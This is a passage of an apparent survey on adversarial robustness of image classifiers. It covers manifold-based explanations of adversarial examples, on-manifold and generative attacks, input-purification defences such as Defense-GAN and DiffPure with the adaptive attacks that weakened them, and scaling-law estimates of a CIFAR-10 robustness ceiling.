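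Some attacks that keep the usual ℓ∞ limit may produce more natural-looking images than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Unknown Disturbances via Inverse Gradient Sample*, introduced IGSA, an attack meant to keep working after its images are blurred, compressed or rotated. At each step, it looks for the small disturbance that would do most to undo the attack, then adjusts the perturbation to withstand it. They report that IGSA's images score about as well as clean ones on a test for unusual inputs, while images from other attacks score significantly lower. They take this as evidence that IGSA's images are more realistic. However, the test uses an energy computed from a classifier's scores, so an attack that makes the classifier robustly confident in a wrong answer could do well on it without producing images that look any more like photographs.

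### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues also propose an explanation for why the nearest errors lie off the manifold. In their dimpled manifold model, the natural images are like a horizontal sheet floating in a room, with patches of cats and patches of guacamole. The decision boundary is a second sheet that lies almost flat against the first, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than forming vertical walls between the patches as one might expect. The shortest way across the boundary is then straight up or down, away from all natural images.

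According to the model, the boundary first moves quickly towards the image manifold during training, then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. Steep gradients in the normal direction allow the dimples to be shallow and the boundary to bend gently. The model explains why adversarial perturbations are tiny and look like noise instead of the target class. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to bend more sharply between neighbouring images. This would explain why such training is harder and reduces accuracy.

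Shamir and colleagues use the dimpled model to interpret a puzzling 2019 experiment by Ilyas and others, which they describe in simplified form. The experimenters perturb pictures of cats until a network classifies them as guacamole, and pictures of guacamole until it classifies them as cats. They then train a second network only on these perturbed pictures, labelled with the wrong answers. The second network still labels many unaltered test images correctly. In their interpretation, the perturbed pictures form a separate sheet, shifted just past the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary follows the shifted sheet closely, then dimples back towards the original images and ends up in about the same place as the first network's.

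The direct evidence comes mostly from low-dimensional cases, a line in a plane and a plane in three-dimensional space, where plots of the boundary show both phases. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but a boundary can move closer to the images without lying parallel to the manifold. Shamir and colleagues also acknowledge that the distance was already small before training.

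Another claim of the dimpled model is that networks develop steep normal gradients because these make training easier. In the two-layer networks of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, described in the previous section, such gradients were instead left over from the random initial weights. Measuring the tangential and normal parts of perturbations doesn't distinguish these explanations, because gradients left over from random weights would also produce perturbations about as tangential as random ones.

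### Errors on an exactly known manifold

The remaining claim is that classifiers are accurate on the manifold. A classifier can be highly accurate on random images and still have an error close to each of them. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, showed this on artificial data whose manifold did not have to be estimated. The two classes are spheres around the same centre in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The attack takes gradient steps to maximise the loss and rescales the point to its original length after each step. This keeps the point on its sphere, where the true label can't change.

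A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The geometry of the sphere explains most of this. Of all error sets of a given size, a cap, the piece that a flat cut removes from the sphere, has the greatest average distance from other points. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator parallel to the cut. A cap that holds a share 1 − p of the sphere begins about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n from that equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a classifier with accuracy p, this is also roughly the largest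 possible average distance to an error.

With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Doubling it would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. At one error in ten million, the limit is still only 0.23, not far above the network's measured 0.18. Gilmer and colleagues compared three quite different architectures, and all came close to the limit for their error rates.

Errors on the spheres are avoidable, though. One of the architectures has an ellipsoidal decision boundary defined by 500 coefficients, and it makes no errors if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it met this condition. With a million examples, most of the coefficients fell outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. The effects of the wrong coefficients average out at a typical point, but an attacker can pick a point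 where they cause an error.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gives a nearly perfect and robust classifier on the same spheres from a modest amount of data. The argument relies on distances between points. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, so two points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while a point on the inner sphere and one on the outer are typically √(1 + 1.3²) = 1.64 apart. A small perturbation can't close that gap, so a point's class can be reliably determined from its distances to known examples.

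The limit does not apply directly to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such results as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Gilmer and colleagues reached a similar view by testing MNIST, whose images vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in the rest. On such data, test error alone is a poor guide to how close the errors are. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified fewer digits, 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was 1.3. Another hypothetical set, defined by a cutoff along a direction in which digits barely vary, contained 0.01% of them and lay at an average distance of 0.084.

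How well high accuracy protects a classifier also depends on the number of dimensions. The attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, although it may have missed some. By the same formula, a 1% error rate in 20 dimensions allows an average distance of about 0.5. If photographs of one class vary in only about 20 directions, high accuracy would protect a classifier against confined attacks much better than it does on the 500-dimensional spheres.

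### Errors on estimated image manifolds

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as a natural image that the classifier gets wrong even though its original label is still the most probable one. To find one, they encode an image, change each number in its code by up to 0.3 to maximise the classifier's loss, and decode the result. Using a generator trained on one class is supposed to keep the label unchanged. Gradients pass through the decoder, so the attack needs no separate tangent step or projection.

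The attack found errors on every dataset, although they were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were recognisable. For example, an 8 lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar. Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared test error with the attack's success rate. Both fell as training data increased, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed.

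"Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization" concludes that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as generalisation, meaning accuracy on new images. This is right in that every on-manifold adversarial example is also an ordinary mistake, which a random test image could in principle reveal. But the test error and the attack's success rate can still be far apart, because the first is the share of images that are misclassified and the second is the share that have a misclassified image nearby. On the 500-dimensional spheres of "Adversarial Spheres", the test error was too small to measure, while the attack succeeded on most points. On the FONTS dataset the two rates rose and fell together, perhaps because letters vary in so few ways.

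The results are also less clear because the manifolds are only estimated. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some generated images, such as a misshapen "A", are not on the true manifold. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, most of the adversarial faces were not very realistic. On Fashion-MNIST the link with test error was weaker, which they attribute to generated images that don't resemble real mistakes closely enough. A generator may also never produce some genuine images, such as an unusual shirt, in which case the attack misses any mistakes the classifier makes on them.

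### Training on or near the manifold

If on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues found a significant improvement on FONTS using the exact manifold, especially with few training images. The benefit was still significant on EMNIST but smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator fits less well. It returned when they replaced the generator with a search over shifts, rotations and similar transformations known to be harmless.

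Such training does not replace ordinary adversarial training. Combining the two gave higher accuracy but less robustness to ordinary attacks. Ordinary adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy on FONTS. Stutz and colleagues suggest that this is because the network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns on top of the actual task.

Yi and colleagues try to reduce that burden by choosing which perturbed images to train on. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network and found that batches of images whose perturbations had a larger tangential part tended to have a lower loss. They infer that perturbations with a large normal part distort the decision boundary and hurt accuracy. But they compared different images, not two perturbations of the same image, and images that are hard to attack might have both a lower loss and more tangential perturbations.

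TART perturbs every training image at the full radius and measures the tangential part of each perturbation. It then trains on the perturbed versions of the half of each batch with the larger tangential parts, and on the clean originals of the other half. The table compares TART with standard adversarial training at ℓ∞ radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images.

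| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.53% | 35.89% | 49.94% | 25.34% |
| TART | 83.47% | 36.58% | 53.19% | 25.11% |

Clean accuracy rises by two to three points, and robust accuracy barely changes. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the manifold, because half of TART's training images are clean, which could raise clean accuracy however those images were chosen. When Yi and colleagues used the originals of only a quarter of the images, clean accuracy was 82.14%, between the other two results. Their CIFAR-10 comparisons don't include a version that picks the clean half at random. All the robust accuracies are low by current standards, no doubt partly because the method stores a tangent space for each training image and so can't use random crops and flips.

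Better evidence comes from artificial data on a hemisphere placed in 100 to 400 dimensions, where the tangent space is known exactly. Yi and colleagues reversed the selection by perturbing the images with the smallest tangential parts, while keeping the amount of clean data the same. TART did better than this reversed version in all 18 settings on both clean and robust accuracy. In one setting, TART reached 95.3% clean and 63.1% robust accuracy, compared with 91.9% and 57.5% for the reversed version. So the choice of perturbations can matter when the manifold is known. The theoretical argument is less convincing. It bounds the difference in error between clean and perturbed images by four times the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap. Once perturbed images leave the manifold, the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance is 1, its maximum,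 regardless of the size of the normal part.

### Attacks that use generative models

Recent attacks often drop the tangent space and let a generative model decide which images count as valid. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, start from an earlier formulation that turns an attack into random sampling. The attacker draws an image x′ with a probability proportional to

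exp(−c·f(x′, t)) · exp(−D(x, x′)),

where f is small when the classifier assigns the target class t, c sets how much that matters, and D is the distance from the original image x. If D is the squared ℓ2 distance, the second factor is a normal distribution centred on x, a soft version of the ℓ2 ball. The earlier method replaced this factor with a generative model fitted to the single image x. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a model fitted to many images of the same "concept", such as one particular dog.

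In their main example, the concept is a long-eared corgi. They fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on a handful of photographs of the dog and have GPT-4o write prompts that place it in new poses and settings. They then fit the diffusion model that replaces the distance limit to the resulting pictures. The attack generates several candidates and keeps the best. A successful image shows the same corgi, perhaps from another side and against another background, but the classifier gives it the label the attacker wanted.

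Zhang and colleagues report higher success rates than the single-image method when the attack has to produce a chosen class. They also prove that, under their assumptions, spreading out the second factor brings it closer to the distribution of images that fool the classifier. A higher success rate is expected because the attacker has far more images to choose from, so it does not show that the classifier is weaker near any particular photograph.

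These success rates can't be compared with those of ℓp attacks, because a new picture of the corgi lies far outside any of the usual ℓp balls. A success therefore gives no upper bound on robust accuracy within those balls. The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. A classifier that mislabels 5% of ordinary corgi pictures would get at least one wrong in 92% of random sets of 50, without any attack. Getting one chosen wrong class by luck is much rarer, but more samples and a broader concept still raise the success rate.

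IGSA keeps an ℓ∞ limit, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet, but many of its published rates measure how often the attack still works after its images are altered, not robust accuracy. Most of the attacks compared succeeded nearly every time on unaltered adversarial images, but their success rates differed once those images were altered. On one ImageNet network, projected gradient descent succeeded 2.1% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 50, while IGSA succeeded 95.8% of the time. After a combination of resizing, rotation and perspective distortion, the rates were 0% and 35.4%. Against two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that IGSA succeeded on 91.8% and 90.9% of images when any wrong class counted, but on only 27.3% and 23.9% when it had to produce a chosen class.

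In a concept-based attack, the allowed set of images depends on the generator, the photographs used to fine-tune it and the wording of the prompts. If the generator never produces a view of the corgi from behind, the attack is unlikely to find errors on such views. If it sometimes produces a different dog, some of the successful images may not show the original concept. Two teams that attack the same classifier with different generators therefore measure its robustness over different sets of images.

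## Defences that turn the input back into a valid image

If ordinary attacks work by leaving the natural-image manifold, a defender could move every incoming image back onto it before classifying it. Such defences use a cleaning step g to map any input z to a nearby valid image g(z), then pass only g(z) to the classifier f. "Valid" may mean anything from having few grey levels to looking like a photograph. The attacker's allowed set S stays the same, but the attacker now targets f(g(z)) instead of f(z). Bai and colleagues' reset of inserted pixels was a simple cleaning step.

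### How cleaning can fail

Suppose g always returns a valid image, and the attacker changes an image x with label y into an input z. The attack succeeds if f(g(z)) differs from y. This can happen because g produces a valid image of the wrong class, or because g(z) still shows class y but f misclassifies it. A better g can prevent the first error, but the second is an on-manifold error in the classifier.

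An ideal cleaning step g would replace each input with the nearest valid image. Suppose x is valid and z lies within ε of x. Then g(z) is at most ε from z, because g picks the nearest valid image and x is already that close. So g(z) lies within 2ε of x. The attacker can also get any valid image within ε of x through to the model f by submitting it, since g leaves valid images unchanged.

The defended classifier's robust accuracy at radius ε is therefore at least that of f alone at radius 2ε and at most that of f alone at radius ε, where both bounds are measured against an attacker restricted to valid images. Even perfect cleaning protects no better than forbidding attackers from submitting invalid images.

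### What a failed attack can prove

A defender may claim that attacks which ignore the cleaning step g fail, or make the stronger claim that no allowed perturbation succeeds against f(g(z)). To support the first claim, the defender only needs to compute adversarial images for the classifier f alone, clean them with g, and count how many f then classifies correctly. The result applies only to the attacks and settings tested.

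The stronger claim is about every member of S, so it needs a certificate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) stress in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Without a certificate, the best evidence comes from an adaptive attack designed with full knowledge of g, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

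Adaptive attacks need a usable gradient of f(g(z)), which cleaning often destroys. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, random cleaning gives a different gradient each time, and many repeated cleaning steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and found them in seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

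They also list five signs of the problem. One is that an attack with no size limit fails on some images, when it should always succeed because the attacker could submit a picture of something else. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers now treat a defence without these signs as sound. The signs can discredit a robustness figure, but their absence does not confirm it, because the list does not cover every case of obfuscation.

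### Fewer grey levels

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduces each pixel value to i bits by multiplying it by 2^i − 1, rounding, and dividing by the same number. One bit leaves only black and white, while four bits leave 16 values, spaced 17 grey levels apart. The table gives the average accuracy under ten attacks on MNIST, eleven on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. None of the attacks took the rounding into account.

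| Dataset and depth | Unaltered images, before and after rounding | Attacked images | Attacked, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 99.43%, 99.33% | 13.00% | 62.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 94.84%, 93.11% | 2.27% | 44.82% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 69.70%, 68.00% | 2.78% | 52.11% |

These figures support only the weaker claim, and Xu and colleagues do not propose rounding alone as a defence. Their example is an image whose values are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture.

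Coarse rounding may do little to protect a photograph, as the example of a linear classifier shows. Suppose the defence rounds to four bits and the attacker, limited to the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, wants to raise a certain pixel value. The rounding thresholds are 17 levels apart, so a rise of eight levels crosses one for 8 of every 17 possible starting values. Rounding turns each of those rises into 17 levels and erases the rise for the other nine. The average gain is therefore 17 × 8/17 = 8 levels, exactly what the attacker would gain without the defence.

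MNIST is different because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. When pixels are rounded to one bit and the perturbation radius is 0.3, an attacker cannot flip a value below 0.2 or above 0.8. Rounding therefore reduces the set of images that an attacker can show the classifier.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, directly attacked classifiers that round their input. Their search started from several random points and checked after every step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier. It succeeded on every image, though with larger perturbations. The mean ℓ2 length rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST images rounded to one bit, and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10 images rounded to three bits.

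Much of the CIFAR-10 increase is probably because the search did not use the rounding thresholds to choose its steps. An attacker who knows the thresholds can pick values right beside them, where a tiny change moves the rounded value by 36 levels. By the linear calculation, this attacker would need a shorter perturbation than without the defence.

Xu and colleagues proposed a detector that compares the classifier's output on the original image with its output on rounded and smoothed versions, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. It caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, while rejecting 4 to 5% of legitimate images. Again, these attacks were not designed to evade the defence. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, evaded the detector on both datasets using stronger settings of existing attacks, with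 little visible distortion. The detector's success therefore depended on the attack settings, even for attacks not designed to evade it.

He et al. added the detector's score to their attack's objective and reported 100% success on MNIST. Xu et al. reran this attack against a stricter detector and a different classifier. With no limit on the perturbation, it succeeded on 68% of images. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, the rate fell to 1%. If they clipped only after the search, as their description suggests, the 1% is weak evidence of what an attack could achieve within that limit. Capping sparse perturbations after the search caused a similar drop in success.

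They also tried choosing the rounding threshold at random. With no limit on perturbation size, this lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attack designed for three thresholds at once raised it to 46.5%.

### JPEG compression

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* treats compression as a rough projection back onto the set of JPEG images. Its experiments used FGSM on OverFeat, an ImageNet network that classifies 58% of unaltered images correctly.

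| Change per value | Attacked | Attacked, then compressed at quality 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Compression recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy at the smallest radius but only 16% at the largest. To test whether any noise of the same size would work as well, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy took the changes that compression had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels, and added them to the image instead. Accuracy at 1/255 fell to 7%, so the benefit depends on the structure of those changes. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit mainly to the suppression of fine patterns.

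Moderate compression rarely changes what a picture shows, so almost every remaining error is the classifier's. An attacker can search for such errors by taking compression into account, as Shin and Song did. Athalye and colleagues found that a crude approximation of the compression is enough. Since JPEG returns nearly the same image, they compressed the input as usual but computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. This is the simplest case of their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

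They used this idea against a set of ImageNet defences by Guo, Rana and others that included JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. The strongest had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. Under the smallest perturbation limit from those tests, the new attack reduced its accuracy to 0% and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong class every time.

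### Projection onto a generator's images

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaced the fixed rule with a learned set of valid images. It uses a trained generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short code into an image. To clean an input z, it searches for the code c that minimises ‖G(c) − z‖² and passes G(c) to the classifier. The search runs 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random codes, because a single run can get stuck on a poor match.

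On MNIST, one defended classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under FGSM at radius 0.3 and 98.9% under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, compared with 21.7% and 14.1% without the defence. The attacker knew the defence, including its random starting codes. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the robustness to the defence's loop of gradient steps, which an attacker has to differentiate through. With 25 steps instead of 200, accuracy under FGSM was 94.7%. Part of this difference may be real protection, because running more steps also reproduces clean images better. But more steps also make the gradient harder to compute, which is a reason to doubt the measured robustness.

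Athalye and colleagues found clearer evidence that the original test was flawed. In that test, Carlini and Wagner's attack had no size limit, yet it fooled even the most vulnerable defended classifier on only 30% of images. Athalye and colleagues avoided the loop by searching directly among the generator's outputs for an image that looked like the original digit but fooled the classifier. The search always succeeded, with perturbations on average 1.46 times as long as those needed to fool the unprotected classifier. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, so the classifier would misclassify all of them.

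In practice, Defense-GAN did not fail on every adversarial image that its generator G can produce exactly, because its imperfect search alters even these images. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA to attack the search itself, which reduced accuracy to 55%. The remaining protection comes from errors in the projection rather than from returning images to the manifold, and a better attack might remove it.

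PixelDefend, by Song and others, searches near the input for the most probable image under a generative model that predicts pixels one at a time. Song and others reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% with an attack through the whole defence, which Song and others had dismissed as impractical. At the same radius, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier had 47% accuracy, and putting PixelDefend in front of it did not improve that accuracy.

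### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which first mixes the input with random noise:

√α · z + √(1 − α) · n.

Each entry of n comes from a standard normal distribution, and a smaller α means more noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The perturbation survives if there is too little noise, but too much noise erases the object, and the model may then fill in one of the wrong class. *TARO* (2026) still describes this trade-off as a limit of standard diffusion purification.

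Nie and colleagues prove that noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images closer together, and infer that it washes out the perturbations. The theorem does not establish how quickly this happens. If α = 0.9 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/3 per value, relative to the image. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, or 5.2 times that standard deviation. Someone who knew both the clean and the perturbed image could identify the source of a noisy copy 99.5% of the time. Noise at this level does not wash out the perturbation, so the denoiser has to remove it, and an attacker can target the denoiser.

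For a smaller perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of 0.5, the same observer would be right only 77% of the time. If the defence classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote, the formula for randomised smoothing applies, with the denoiser treated as part of the classifier. Vote shares of 90% and 10% then give a certified ℓ2 radius of about 0.43. This method can therefore prove robustness to short ℓ2 perturbations, but this radius is far too small to cover the usual ℓ∞ ball.

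Nie and colleagues' other theorem bounds the distance between the cleaned image and the original. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise, so it is smallest when there is no cleaning. It limits the damage from cleaning but does not show that cleaning removes the perturbation.

Their evaluation was adaptive. Computing the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so they used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards to recover what they regarded as a full gradient. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and they reported a lead of up to 5.44 points over adversarially trained models.

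### DiffPure under stronger attacks

Later tests lowered this figure considerably. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that ordinary projected gradient descent was more effective than AutoAttack against such defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss on the intermediate images and reported 46.88% accuracy. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient and averaged it over many random draws of the noise. It used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate images and recalculates everything else when needed. More steps or draws did not make the attack stronger.

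*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) compared exact and approximate gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Results in the rows marked with an asterisk use the classifier's output averaged over 50 random cleanings of each attacked image.

| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Treating the cleaning as if it did nothing (BPDA)* | 86.08% |
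| Adjoint method, as first reported | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, rechecked* | 61.57% |
| DiffAttack, as first reported | 46.88% |
| Exact gradient, adaptive step size* | 42.75% |
| Exact gradient, fixed step size* | 41.76% |

BPDA, which defeated JPEG compression, barely works against diffusion. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that compression and simple filters return almost the same image, whereas diffusion makes large structured changes even to clean inputs. Its measurements also suggest that cleaning rarely restores the original image and more often smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction. The two exact-gradient attacks give similar results, so most of the fall from 70.64% seems to come from using the exact gradient.

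DiffAttack's two figures differ because randomness can also exaggerate an attack's success. Suppose the classifier mislabels an image after 2% of cleanings, whatever the attacker does. An attack that checks one random cleaning after each of 100 steps and stops at the first error would succeed 87% of the time by luck. Du and colleagues avoid this by saving the attacked images and testing them again. Their criterion suits a service that averages over many cleanings. But an attacker needs only one error against a service that cleans each upload once and accepts repeated attempts, so the averaged figure would overstate the defence's robustness there.

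The tests also covered other norms, datasets and cleaning models. One was DDPM, a version of diffusion that works in discrete steps. Another was an energy-based model, which cleans an image by taking 1,500 noisy steps towards lower "energy", a learned score that is low for realistic images.

| Cleaning model | Dataset, norm and radius | Approximate gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 89.80% | 77.65% |
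| DDPM | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| DDPM | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 85.10% | 68.23% |
| Energy-based | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 49.80% | 6.08% |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |

The approximate figures for CIFAR-10 are for BPDA, and those for ImageNet are Nie and colleagues' own. Both diffusion models are much more robust at the ℓ2 radius, as expected from the calculation about noise. The ImageNet results come from only 100 images, and the classifiers got 90% of them right without any defence or attack. These images were probably easier than average, so the true fall may be larger.

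On CIFAR-10, adversarial training is now well ahead of DiffPure under the ℓ∞ limit. If its best models were at most 5.44 points behind DiffPure's original 70.64%, their robust accuracy was at least 65%, compared with about 42% for DiffPure under exact gradients. The best model on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28% at the same radius. The attacks and test images differ, but with 510 images the sampling error is only about four points either way. On ImageNet, Nie and colleagues reported a lead of up to 7.68 points for DiffPure, but both falls in the table, 19 and 10 points, are larger.

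Researchers continue to propose new purifiers, and some now test them more strictly. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 attack steps, averages each gradient over 20 random draws, and runs AutoAttack with full gradients to compare its purifier with adversarial training. It uses an ℓ2 radius of 1, so its ℓ2 results can't be compared with those at radius 0.5. *TARO* notes that attacking purifiers that solve an optimisation problem requires higher-order gradients, because the attack has to differentiate through a step that already uses a gradient.

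How well cleaning works also depends on the generative model's training images. Du and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 images with a DDPM trained on pictures of food. Accuracy was 82.75% on unattacked images but fell to 7.65% under an exact-gradient ℓ∞ attack. With a model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet pictures, accuracy under the same attack was 37.89%, slightly above the result for a model trained on CIFAR-10.

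## Whether the perturbed image still shows the same thing

An attack or a cleaning step can produce a realistic image of a different class from the original. If a perturbation turns a photograph of a horse into a natural-looking picture of a dog, a benchmark counts the answer "dog" as an error because it compares the answer with the original photograph's label.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes robust accuracy from correctness on the perturbed image. Let h be the classifier and h*(x) the true label of an image x. Robust accuracy requires the classifier to keep giving the original image's true label, h(x + δ) = h*(x), for every allowed perturbation δ. Correctness would require it to give the perturbed image's true label, h(x + δ) = h*(x + δ). The two conditions are equivalent only if no allowed perturbation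 changes the true label. Otherwise, benchmarks can understate a classifier's robustness, and adversarial training can teach it to keep the original label when the image has come to show something else.

### Two images on a line

In a simple example, each image is a single pixel value, and its true class is A if the value is below 0.45 and B otherwise. The test set contains one image of each class, with values 0.40 and 0.60. The table shows the best result any classifier could achieve at three perturbation radii, alongside the result for the true labelling h*.

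| Radius | Allowed set around A | Allowed set around B | Best possible robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 50% | 50% |

At radius 0.15 the two sets overlap, and both contain 0.5. Any label a classifier gives to 0.5 is wrong for at least one of the two images, so no classifier can be robust on both.

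In the middle row, a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 gets perfect robust accuracy, although it mislabels everything from 0.45 up to 0.5. The true labelling gets only 50%, because its label correctly changes inside the set around A. Perfect robust accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the radius was small enough.

### A predicted ceiling for CIFAR-10

By early 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was about 71%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger networks and more data would close the gap. They adversarially trained WideResNets, a common type of image network, with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted scaling laws, which predict the loss from the size of the network and of the dataset.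 For perfect synthetic images, one of these laws is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but the 0.48 remains. With images from the best generators they had, the remainder is about 0.56.

A straight line fitted to their results gives accuracy under attack as 1.2575 − 0.7496L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, their reported ceiling of about 90%. A loss of 0.56 gives 84%, the limit for their existing generators however large the network and dataset. A second formula, fitted to more of the training runs, gives a remaining loss of 0.52 rather than 0.48 for perfect images, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%.

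The laws were useful for planning. According to them, the previous record network was too large for the computation spent on training it. A network with less than a third of its parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record network. With more computation, a network of 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images reached 73.71%, a record at the time, and classified 93.68% of unperturbed images correctly. For that network and the best generators, the first law predicts about 73.6% under a slightly weaker attack, roughly one percentage point below the measured accuracy.

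The ceiling is a much longer extrapolation, because none of the networks came close to a loss of 0.48. The line that converts loss to accuracy cannot hold everywhere, since it gives 126% at zero loss. The loss also combines performance on clean and attacked images, so a lower limit on the loss doesn't necessarily mean that some images are impossible to classify. And the constants apply only to WideResNets. The laws do establish fairly well that scaling alone would be impractically slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect data, reaching 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

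### What people saw in the attacked images

To find out what causes the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, choosing one of the ten classes for each image and marking their confidence as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

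The three people classified about 64% of the attacked versions correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. To estimate human performance on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, which gives (7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629)/10,000, or about 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of these, about 284 images, the network and most participants gave the same wrong answer. They call these images deceptive and the other invalid ones ambiguous. They conclude that ℓ∞ attacks on robust networks create images that no longer fit their labels, and that this explains the ceiling.

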